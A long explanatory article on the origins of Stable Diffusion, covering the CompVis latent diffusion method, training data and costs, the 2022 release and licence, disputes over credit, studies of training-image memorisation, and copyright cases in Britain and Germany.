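# LMU Munich's CompVis Group and the Origins of Stable Diffusion

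## Ommer's research group and how latent diffusion works

Björn Ommer leads CompVis, the Computer Vision and Learning research group at LMU Munich. In December 2021 the group published latent diffusion, a method of generating images that needs less computing power because it does most of the work on a compressed version of the image. A larger version of the model became Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers a network has learned) became public in August 2022.

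Ommer, born in 1981, studied computer science at Bonn with a minor in physics, earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich and worked as a postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley. He became a professor at Heidelberg University in 2009 and moved to LMU in 2021, according to LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023), a profile in the university's magazine. He wrote the latent diffusion paper with four other people. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz were his doctoral students. Rombach had studied physics at Heidelberg, began his doctorate there in 2020 and moved to Munich with the group a year later, according to *Robin Rombach*, a SIGGRAPH Asia conference biography. Patrick Esser had worked in the group at Heidelberg and was by then at Runway, which makes video-editing tools.

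*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) names two German public funders. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy supported the work through a project on safe AI for automated driving, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) supported it through a research grant.

### Compressing images before generating them

A computer normally stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Esser said in an interview with Runway that he had spent four years with Rombach and others at CompVis looking for representations better suited to making images.

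*Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020), written while the group was still at Heidelberg, introduced a way to generate images with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 positions and more than four billion pairs of them, too many to process in practice. The paper's VQGAN model reduces such an image to a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 positions. An encoder network turns each region of the image into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of typically 1,024 visual building blocks. A decoder network rebuilds the image from these entries. The transformer composes new images by predicting one codebook entry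 after another, much as a language model composes text.

VQGAN had to compress images heavily because 256 entries was the longest sequence on which the group could train its transformer with 12 gigabytes of GPU memory. Beyond a certain level of compression, the decoder reconstructed images poorly. Diffusion models, which were improving quickly at the time, can handle larger grids with a reasonable amount of computation, so they need less compression. Esser called the move to diffusion models "a natural evolution".

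### Diffusion on pixels and what it cost

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe on which the CompVis work builds. Take a training image $x_0$ and pick a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution, one number for every value in the image, and mix the two:

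$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

A preset schedule lowers $\bar\alpha_t$ from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ looks like the original image and $x_{1000}$ looks like television static. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training compares this output with the noise that was added, adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference, and repeats with another image and step number.

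Generation reverses this process, starting with pure noise at step 1,000. The network estimates the noise in the array, and the sampling procedure subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. The result goes back into the network as step 999. After a thousand passes, a new image is left. Later samplers, notably DDIM, take larger steps and often need only 50 to 250 passes.

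Each pass handles the full image, so the method required a lot of computation. The strongest pixel-based model of 2021 was OpenAI's ADM. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) put the training of one version for 256-pixel images at 962 V100-days, or more than two and a half years on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. Their largest system for 512-pixel images took 1,914 V100-days. Rombach and colleagues cited a range of 150 to 1,000 V100-days for the most powerful models. They added that producing 50,000 images took about five days on an A100, the V100's successor, or nearly nine seconds an image.

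Much of that effort went into imperceptible detail, which Ho and colleagues had found made up most of the information in their model's encoding of an image. Training can give such detail less weight in the loss, but the network still has to process every pixel on every pass. A pixel model has to discard this detail while also learning what pictures contain and how their parts fit together. Rombach and colleagues separated the two jobs so that another network could discard the detail in advance. Ommer explained the idea to LMU using the example of a meadow. Hardly anyone cares which way a particular blade of grass points, so the system can keep the essence of the scene and generate the blades afterwards.

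### The parts of latent diffusion

The separate network is an autoencoder that CompVis adapted from VQGAN. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ rebuilds an image from the latent. The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a compression factor $f$.

Training the autoencoder only to match pixels would give blurry pictures, because a blur has the lowest average error when the exact texture is unknown. Rombach and colleagues therefore used two other losses. A perceptual loss compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and rebuilt images, which tracks human judgement better than comparing pixels. An adversarial loss comes from a separate network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish patches of original images from patches of reconstructions,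 while the autoencoder is trained to make them harder to distinguish.

The latent must also be regularised, or its values could spread over any range and make the later noise schedule meaningless. The group tried two forms of regularisation, both deliberately weak because a stronger one would lose detail. One adds a penalty when the latent values stray from a standard normal distribution, with a weight of only about one in a million. The other keeps a VQGAN-style codebook but moves it into the decoder, so the diffusion model works with the values before they are rounded to codebook entries.

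For an image of 512 by 512 pixels the saving is easy to work out. With three colour values per pixel it has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. At a compression factor of 8 each side shrinks to 64, and with four values per position the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. (This counts numbers and not bytes on a disk, and computing time does not fall by the same factor.)

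Once the autoencoder is ready, its weights stay as they are and the diffusion model trains on latents. The recipe is that of Ho and colleagues with $z$ in the place of $x$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training reduces the loss $L$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over encoded training images $\mathcal{E}(x)$, random noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and random steps $t$. The network, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ from the noisy latent $z_t$ at step $t$. The double bars with the two small 2s mean the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted noise.

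The network is a U-Net, which passes the latent through layers that shrink it step by step, bringing distant parts of the picture close together, and then through layers that enlarge it again. Direct links between layers of equal size carry fine spatial information across. Most layers are convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. Convolutions suit images well, and they let the group use a latent of 64 by 64, whereas the earlier transformer was limited to 16 by 16.

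Text enters through cross-attention. A transformer turns the prompt, cut into at most 77 word pieces, into a list of vectors. At several depths in the U-Net, each position of the latent produces a query vector $Q$, and each word piece produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The products of queries and keys measure how relevant each word piece is to each position, the softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one, and the position receives the values mixed in those shares. A patch that is turning into a dog's head can thus draw mainly on the word "dog". In the 2021 model the text transformer and the U-Net trained together. The same mechanism accepts class labels or a layout of labelled boxes, and for tasks such as filling a hole in a photograph the group simply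 stacked the known picture on top of the noisy latent as extra input.

Generating an image starts with a small array of pure noise. The U-Net removes the noise over some 50 to 250 passes, using the prompt in each one. The decoder then runs once to produce the full-size picture, and this is the only step at full resolution. The group trained the autoencoder once and then built many diffusion models on the same latent space.

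### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

To find out how much to compress, Rombach and colleagues trained six models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with compression factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A factor of 1 means ordinary diffusion on pixels. Each model had just under 400 million parameters and trained for two million steps on a single A100. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using the features of a recognition network; lower is better. Dhariwal and Nichol, who also used FID, caution that it is an imperfect proxy, although it agrees well with human judgement.

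The models with factors 1 and 2 learned slowly, and the one with factor 32 stopped improving early because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. Factors 4 to 16 worked well, and after two million steps the model with factor 8 scored 38 FID points better than the one trained on pixels. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. The pixel model used so much memory that each training step could include only 7 images, compared with 64 at factor 8, so it processed about 14 million images over the whole run while the factor 8 model processed 128 million. The result is a fair measure of what each method can achieve on one GPU, but it doesn't establish that the gap would be 38 points if both models had trained on the same amount of data.

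To compare their ImageNet model with other groups' models, Rombach and colleagues retrained it with larger batches and published the new scores in a second version of the paper in 2022. The retrained model reached an FID of 3.60 with 400 million parameters, while ADM-G, the version of OpenAI's ADM that uses a classifier to steer the image towards its class, scored 4.59 with 608 million. Training took 271 V100-days plus 29 for the autoencoder, compared with 962 for ADM-G. Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI also had a better system, which generated small images and enlarged them with a second diffusion model. It scored 3.85 and took 359 V100-days to train, so latent diffusion's lead over it was much smaller.

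The score of 3.60 also depends on guidance, in which the network predicts the noise once with the label or prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, the same model scored 10.56, close to unguided ADM's 10.94. Guidance improves fidelity but reduces variety. With it, recall, which measures how much of the real images' range a model covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48.

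The second version also added the text-to-image model, which had 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard test set of everyday scenes, it scored 12.63 with guidance and 23.31 without. OpenAI's GLIDE, a diffusion model with 6 billion parameters, scored 12.24. With guidance, the CompVis model was therefore only slightly worse than GLIDE at about a quarter of the size. This may be the paper's most significant result, since the method was meant to need less hardware.

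The group's cleanest test of speed was inpainting, the filling of missing regions. It compared a pixel model with latent models at factor 4, all with the same number of parameters. One round through the training data, including validation, took 20.7 hours on pixels and between 6.7 and 7.7 hours on latents, which made the latent models at least 2.7 times faster. Their FID was also better by a factor of about 1.6. The latent at this setting has one-sixteenth as many numbers as the image, but training sped up by much less than this reduction would allow in theory. Generation sped up more, nearly fourfold at 256 pixels and almost fivefold at 512. In a user study, people preferred the latent model's repairs to those of LaMa, a specialised inpainting system, in 68% of direct comparisons.

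Latent diffusion's main competitors for narrow subjects were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images in a single pass and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. On three of four datasets without text or labels, the best GAN in the paper's comparison had a better FID than latent diffusion.

| Dataset (256 × 256 pixels) | FID, latent diffusion | FID, best GAN listed | Recall, latent diffusion | Recall, same GAN |
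|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | 5.11 | 8.0 | 0.49 | not given |
| FFHQ (faces) | 4.98 | 3.08 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| LSUN Churches | 4.02 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| LSUN Bedrooms | 2.95 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The GAN's images were closer to the real ones as a set than latent diffusion's were, but they had lower recall, meaning they covered less of the real images' range. On bedrooms, the pixel-based ADM also beat latent diffusion, with an FID of 1.90, although it had twice the parameters and used about four times the training resources.

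Rombach and colleagues acknowledged two technical weaknesses. Sampling was still slower than with a GAN because the U-Net has to run many times in sequence. The diffusion model also cannot recover detail that the autoencoder loses, which matters for tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. They suspected that their own models for enlarging images were already limited by this. SR3, a competing pixel-based model, rendered fine structures more coherently. They also warned briefly about deepfakes and models that reveal their training data.

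Five years on, latent diffusion is still the dominant recipe for generating images and video, according to *Decoding Without a Decoder* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which reports ImageNet FIDs of 1.06 for its best latent-based model and 1.43 for its best pixel-based one. Some newer systems have gone back to pixels, including HiDream-O1-Image, described in the survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) supports using both, because large models learned faster on latents but generated images 3.18 to 4.75 times faster after they were converted to pixels and tuned further.

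## How the research model was trained, credited and released as Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, CompVis announced a web demo of its 1.45-billion-parameter text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion followed that summer, with the same basic design and a compression factor of 8. Esser told Runway that it was "really the same model", with slight changes and more resources behind it. Those resources came from Stability AI, a London start-up run by former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque.

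The main change to the network was in how it handles text. Following Google's Imagen, Rombach and Esser used a text encoder with fixed weights instead of training a text transformer along with the U-Net. The encoder came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions in a compatible way. The U-Net has 860 million parameters and the text encoder 123 million, according to CompVis' *README from CompVis/stable-diffusion*. Together they have about a third fewer parameters than the research model, but training used more data and computing.

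### The data and the training run

The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion links to captioned web images, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Stable Diffusion used mainly the part with English captions, which has 2.32 billion images according to Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*.

Rombach and Esser described the training in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. They produced four versions of the weights:

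| Version | Starting point | Steps | Image size | Training data | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1, first stage | new U-Net | 237,000 | 256 × 256 | English part of LAION-5B | 485 million |
| v1-1, second stage | first stage | 194,000 | 512 × 512 | 170 million images of at least 1024 × 1024 | 397 million |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 | 512 × 512 | "improved aesthetics" subset | 1,055 million |
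| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 | 512 × 512 | same subset as v1-2 | 399 million |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 | 512 × 512 | "aesthetics v2 5+" subset | 461 million |

The last column shows the number of steps multiplied by 2,048, the number of images in each batch, assuming a constant batch size. On that assumption, v1-4 had processed about 2.4 billion images by the end, counting repeats. The first stage covered at most about a fifth of the English images, and the second went through its smaller set more than twice.

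For v1-2, the developers kept only English-captioned images with an original size of at least 512 pixels on each side, a predicted aesthetic score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. The aesthetic scores came from a model based on CLIP. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, LAION's aesthetic filtering built on ratings from early testers of Stable Diffusion, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts influenced what the model learned to draw. In the last two versions, the developers also withheld the captions for 10% of the training examples to prepare the network for guidance.

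The developers did not remove duplicate images from the training data, and they noticed that the model had memorised some of them. They also warned that LAION-5B contained adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safety measures. Because the captions were mostly English, the model often defaulted to white and Western subjects and followed prompts in other languages less well. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI said that the datasets respected website settings such as robots.txt, which sites can use to refuse automated collection. The company promised to honour artists' opt-out requests in later releases, but this did not change the versions already published.

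The training ran on 256 A100 GPUs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took 150,000 GPU hours, or a little over 24 days if every GPU ran throughout. The total of 6,250 A100-days is more than twenty times the 300 V100-days that the group's ImageNet model needed, and the A100 is a faster chip. Latent diffusion had reduced the computation needed for each training step, but training Stable Diffusion still took a lot of computation by the standards of a university lab.

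Stability AI wrote in its launch announcement that it had trained the model "over the last month" on its cluster of 4,000 A100s. Running the full cluster for a month would supply nearly 2.9 million GPU hours, about 19 times the figure in the model card. Most likely, the run used 256 of the 4,000 GPUs. Its 24 days fit within the month, and Mostaque said in a podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, that projects typically received between one and 500 A100s.

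The often-repeated cost of $600,000 also comes from Mostaque. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, he was giving the market price of 150,000 hours, or $4 an hour. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, attributes a figure of about $300,000 to Mostaque as well. The 2025 paper *Stretching Each Dollar* puts the cost of its model at $1,890 and calls that 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion models, which implies about $223,000 for the latter. These are estimates, and the price Stability AI paid is unclear. Mostaque reportedly spoke of an 80% discount from Amazon, but a company spokesperson told Forbes there was no special deal.

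A few hundred thousand dollars is therefore a reasonable estimate for the cost of the final run, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Clark reported that Mosaic, a company specialising in efficient training, later trained a comparable model for $160,000 and by May 2023 could do it for less than $50,000.

### The release in August 2022

On 10 August 2022, Stability AI gave researchers who applied access to the weights through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Esser posted the next day that the weights were available on request for research and that a "more permissive release" was in preparation. More than 10,000 people were already testing the model through Stability AI and making 1.7 million images a day. According to the AI Incident Database, somebody reportedly leaked the weights on the forum 4chan before the public release.

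Stable Diffusion was released to the public on 22 August 2022, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) recorded that day. The public version was v1.4, while researchers had earlier received v1.3. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes v1.4 as v1.3 with a few extra training steps, but according to the model card, training for both versions started from v1-2.

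The weights fitted into a file of a few gigabytes. Stability AI had told researchers that the model needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, and by the public release it expected the figure to be 6.9 GB. Many gaming PCs had that much, so people could generate a picture in seconds without sending the prompt to a company. Stability AI also sold access through a website for about $12 per 1,000 prompts. The website blocked prompts that might produce sexual or violent pictures, but the downloaded version did not.

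Stable Diffusion did have an output filter, which Stability AI called the Safety Classifier. It checked finished images and removed those it classed as unwanted. The filter was on by default, but users could adjust it or, according to the news site ActuIA, disable it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used other classifiers in its tests because the built-in one flagged too many harmless images. This gave even users with no interest in explicit pictures a reason to turn the filter off.

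The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), names Rombach and Esser as copyright holders, along with unnamed contributors. It is adapted from the licence of BLOOM, an open language model. It gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, alter and distribute the model, and the licensor claims no rights in the images it generates. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass people, spread falsehoods in order to cause harm, give medical advice or predict who will commit a crime, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but has no obvious way to do so once the model is on someone else's computer.

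Stability AI told users that the licence allowed commercial use. Yet Rombach and Esser wrote in the model card that the model was "intended for research purposes only", and the licence includes a statement that it is "informed by the model card". A company building a product could reasonably have wondered which document to follow.

The wording may be a leftover. An apparently earlier version, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*, lists the licence as "Proprietary", which suggests the developers began the card before settling on open terms. They also based it on the card for the image generator DALL-E Mini. In any case, their list of research uses is broad and includes making artworks and building creative tools.

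On a plain reading, the licence takes precedence over the model card. Its binding restrictions, listed in an attachment, do not ban commercial use. The card is better understood as the developers' advice, especially their warning that the model needed more safety work before anyone put it into a product. The licence did not require companies to do that work.

### Who did what, and who took the credit

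People use "Stable Diffusion" to mean both the method and the trained weights, and much of the argument over credit comes from this ambiguity. CompVis and Esser developed the method, and Esser and Rombach then led the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI supplied the GPUs and LAION the dataset.

Other contributions were smaller or harder to define. Hugging Face hosted the weights. Its legal, ethics and technology teams helped prepare the public release, as did engineers at the cloud company CoreWeave. Katherine Crowson, Stability AI's lead generative AI developer, had already helped CompVis roughly double the speed of guidance in the research model. Stability AI also thanked EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, for its community's support. EleutherAI's lead researcher, Stella Biderman, spoke of "supporting like-minded researchers" but named no specific contribution.

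The parties' accounts credited different contributors. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credited the algorithm to Ommer's group and described Stability AI as a supporter whose servers the researchers had used. It did not mention Runway or LAION, although it listed Esser among the paper's authors. Ommer acknowledged there that the extra computing power and training examples had turned "our AI model" into one of the most powerful of its kind. CompVis credited more partners in its README, thanking Stability AI for a "generous compute donation", LAION for support and Runway for its collaboration. Runway presented Esser as leading the research on "the core model behind Stable Diffusion".

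Stability AI's own account varied. In its announcement to researchers, the company named Esser, Runway, Rombach and LMU as leading the project. In its public release notice twelve days later, it thanked Hugging Face and CoreWeave but named neither LMU nor Runway. Mostaque called the company a "catalyst" in the November 2022 podcast interview, credited Ommer's lab with the earlier work and said that Esser and Rombach had chosen the name Stable Diffusion themselves. In its statement to the House the following May, the company mentioned only unnamed "research partners".

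The first open quarrel came in October 2022, when Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face and Stability AI asked for its removal. In a public discussion thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face's julien-c wrote that Stability AI had called the release a leak of its intellectual property, and that Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and that the new version continued the work Runway had created and published, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

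The licence lets anyone who has received the weights alter and redistribute them, and some commenters in the thread argued that this settled the matter. But it does not establish who had the right to first publish a new version, and neither company explained in the thread what they had agreed about that. Still, Stability AI had a weak public case for sole ownership, because the licence named Rombach and Esser and did not mention the company.

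In June 2023 Forbes published an investigation of Mostaque based on interviews with more than 30 people. Much of it concerned his education and business claims, but the developers of latent diffusion also told Forbes that he had misled the public about where the model came from. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* reported the accusations and the replies. Ommer said that, as far as he knew, Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it". He added that a company with a huge press department "can rebrand history in your interest". Mostaque replied that Stability AI had repeatedly and publicly described itself as a collaborator, alongside LMU and Runway.

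Ommer is right about the method, which CompVis had published eight months before the release, but the trained model also depended on computing power that LMU did not have, as he acknowledged in 2022. The August 2022 announcement and the podcast support Mostaque, because both gave clear credit. But the public release notice and the statement to the House reached people who had less reason to know the history, and neither named the researchers' institutions.

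### From Stability AI to Black Forest Labs

Of the five researchers who wrote the latent diffusion paper, all but Ommer later joined Stability AI. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in March that three of the five had left, and The Decoder's *Stability AI loses key researchers and adds new API services* named Rombach among them. Mostaque resigned as chief executive a few days later, after quarrels with investors and the departure of a series of senior staff, according to Fortune (2024).

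Rombach, Blattmann and Esser founded Black Forest Labs with seven others. The company is based in Freiburg, Germany, and has an office in San Francisco. It launched in August 2024 with an image model called FLUX.1 and $31 million from investors. By October 2026 it had a team of 100 and had raised more than $450 million, and it was valued at $3.25 billion in its December 2025 funding round, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft use its models in their products.

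The company has moved beyond still images. It trained its current generation of models on images, video and audio together because, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), each supplies information the others lack. Its newest model, presented on 3 December in Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), makes a one-megapixel picture in three seconds. The company calls it the world's fastest frontier image model and says it ranks above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in third-party comparisons.

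Rombach, now chief executive of Black Forest Labs, still argues for openness. In a June 2026 speech, published by the company as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), he urged governments and companies to make open and responsible AI development the norm. The company itself is selectively open. Businesses can license and fine-tune FLUX weights, while the public can download a smaller model of 5.6 billion parameters, which the company released in October with *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). Some versions of this model run with 8 GB of graphics memory, roughly what Stable Diffusion needed in 2022.

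Black Forest Labs is less open about its training data than Rombach and Esser were in 2022. Its founders have denied using LAION's data but declined to say what they use instead.

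## Whether the model copies its training images: tests and court cases

Researchers have tried to measure how often Stable Diffusion reproduces its training images, a weakness its developers had already noticed. Courts in Britain, Germany and the United States have considered whether companies infringe copyright when they collect such images, train on them or distribute the resulting weights.

### The argument from size

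LMU's profile of Ommer describes the model's pictures as "not copies, but persuasive inventions". The size of the weights file supports this. The 983 million parameters of the U-Net and text encoder take up 3.9 GB at four bytes each, and the autoencoder brings the total to a little over 4 GB. That is less than two bytes for each of the 2.32 billion images in the English part of LAION-5B, and a single pixel normally takes three.

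The number of training images is less certain than the file size, because training used only part of the English set. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 160 million. Even at that count, the file has only 25 bytes per image, enough for about eight pixels, so it cannot hold a recognisable copy of every image.

The model could still hold copies of some images. A hundred 100-kilobyte pictures would take up 10 megabytes, a quarter of one per cent of the file. The model is more likely to memorise images that appear many times in training, because each appearance shifts the weights slightly towards reconstructing that image. If the same picture keeps appearing with the same caption, the network can reduce its error by learning the picture in detail, and prompting it with that caption may later reproduce the picture.

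Rombach and colleagues warned in 2021 that models can reveal their training data, which they considered a serious concern when the data are personal and people have not consented. They added that nobody yet fully understood how far this applied to image diffusion models. The developers of Stable Diffusion found such memorisation in the model, whose training data still contained duplicates. In CompVis' model card, they then pointed users to a website where they could search the training data to check suspicious pictures.

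### Two searches for copies

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, counted a picture as a copy if it contained an object or background that also appeared, with at most minor variations, in a training image. They had Stable Diffusion v1.4 generate one picture for each of 9,000 captions chosen at random from a set of 12 million training images. A copy-detection network then found the closest training image in that set to each picture and scored their similarity. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, and the researchers found a significant amount of copying among them.

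None of the generated pictures matched the image its caption came from. Instead, certain phrases seemed to trigger the copying. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same sofa from the training data appeared about 20% of the time.

The 1.88% figure is a poor guide to how often the model copies images in ordinary use. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it missed copies of any other images, including Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which the model could also reproduce. On the other hand, captions from the training data may trigger copying more often than prompts that people write themselves.

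Somepalli and colleagues also tested the latent diffusion model that CompVis had trained on ImageNet. They generated 1,000 images in each of 100 classes and found no significant copying, so latent diffusion does not inevitably produce copies. They suspected that Stable Diffusion copied because of a combination of text prompts, very uneven repetition in the data and long training. The training images that its outputs matched most closely had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image. But duplication cannot fully explain copying, because a small model that the researchers trained on only 300 celebrity portraits also copied them heavily.

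Nasr and colleagues, whose group included Nicholas Carlini of Google, used a much stricter definition and looked for near-identical reproductions of whole images. To search where these were most likely, they took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random noise should produce different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly the same as each other. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images.

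This turned up 94 training images that the model had reproduced within a set pixel distance. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye and found 13 more near-copies. They give the total as 109 (although 94 and 13 make 107), or about one for every 3,200 captions they tried. Most of the images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of them, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%. For 35% of the images, the researchers found an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

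The group then tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in the training set and recovered none. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in its training data. It also reproduced images for 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated captions. The researchers thought Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset explained the difference between the two models. They also trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and recovered 1,280 images, or 2.5% of the set.

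The two Stable Diffusion tests measured different things. The 1.88% result includes partial copies generated from random captions, while the result of about 0.03% includes only almost exact copies generated from the captions most likely to produce them. Together, the results are strong evidence that the model copies some images, but they count against describing it as a collage machine. Neither test measures how often an ordinary user gets a copy.

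Removing duplicate images from the training data reduces copying. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), attempts to extract images from large models such as Stable Diffusion clearly succeed more often when there are more duplicates. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still recovered training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image and appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

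Newer research has also made models without text prompts look less safe. *Responsible Diffusion* describes a method that extracts training images from these models by training a classifier on a model's own output and using it in place of a prompt. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on outside help, such as known captions, access to the training set or filtering huge numbers of pictures. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing, because the method may have missed memorised images.

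### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London in January 2023, according to Mondaq. It accused the company of training Stable Diffusion on its pictures without permission. Getty dropped most of its case before the judgment. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim over training because that claim lacked a sufficient link to the UK, and its claim over the model's output after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question.

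Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", the model's weights. Under section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Getty relied on this definition and did not argue that the model contained copies of its photographs.

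Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim in the High Court case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an article. But she held that the weights did not store Getty's works and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

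The judge sided with Getty on several other points. According to Paul Weiss, she noted evidence that Stability AI had used Getty's works in training, probably in the United States, and held that downloading the weights in the UK counted as importing them. She also found that if the weights had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have known or had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty watermarks appeared. Getty won a limited trade mark claim over those watermarks.

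A different reading of "infringing copy" could therefore change the result. In December, the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which she called "both novel and important". She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty has a parallel suit against Stability AI in the United States.

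### The opposite view in Munich

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of model weights in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that their presence in its weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed there only as numbers spread across the network. German law allows copying works for text and data mining (automated analysis), but the court held that this exception did not cover memorisation. The judgment was open to appeal.

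The same court followed this approach in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy of the work. They also considered research on extracting training data.

The ruling conflicts with London's, but the two courts heard different arguments and evidence. GEMA could show a model reproducing particular works, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. The research on Stable Diffusion supports deciding work by work whether the model contains a copy. The comparison with a JPEG suits the hundred or so images that Nasr and colleagues recovered, while "patterns and features" better describes what the model retains from most of the others.

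### The artists' suit and the case against LAION

In January 2023 the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought a class action in California against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. Other artists joined later, and the plaintiffs added Runway as a defendant. The plaintiffs argue that the companies infringed copyright by training on their work and that the models themselves contain protected material.

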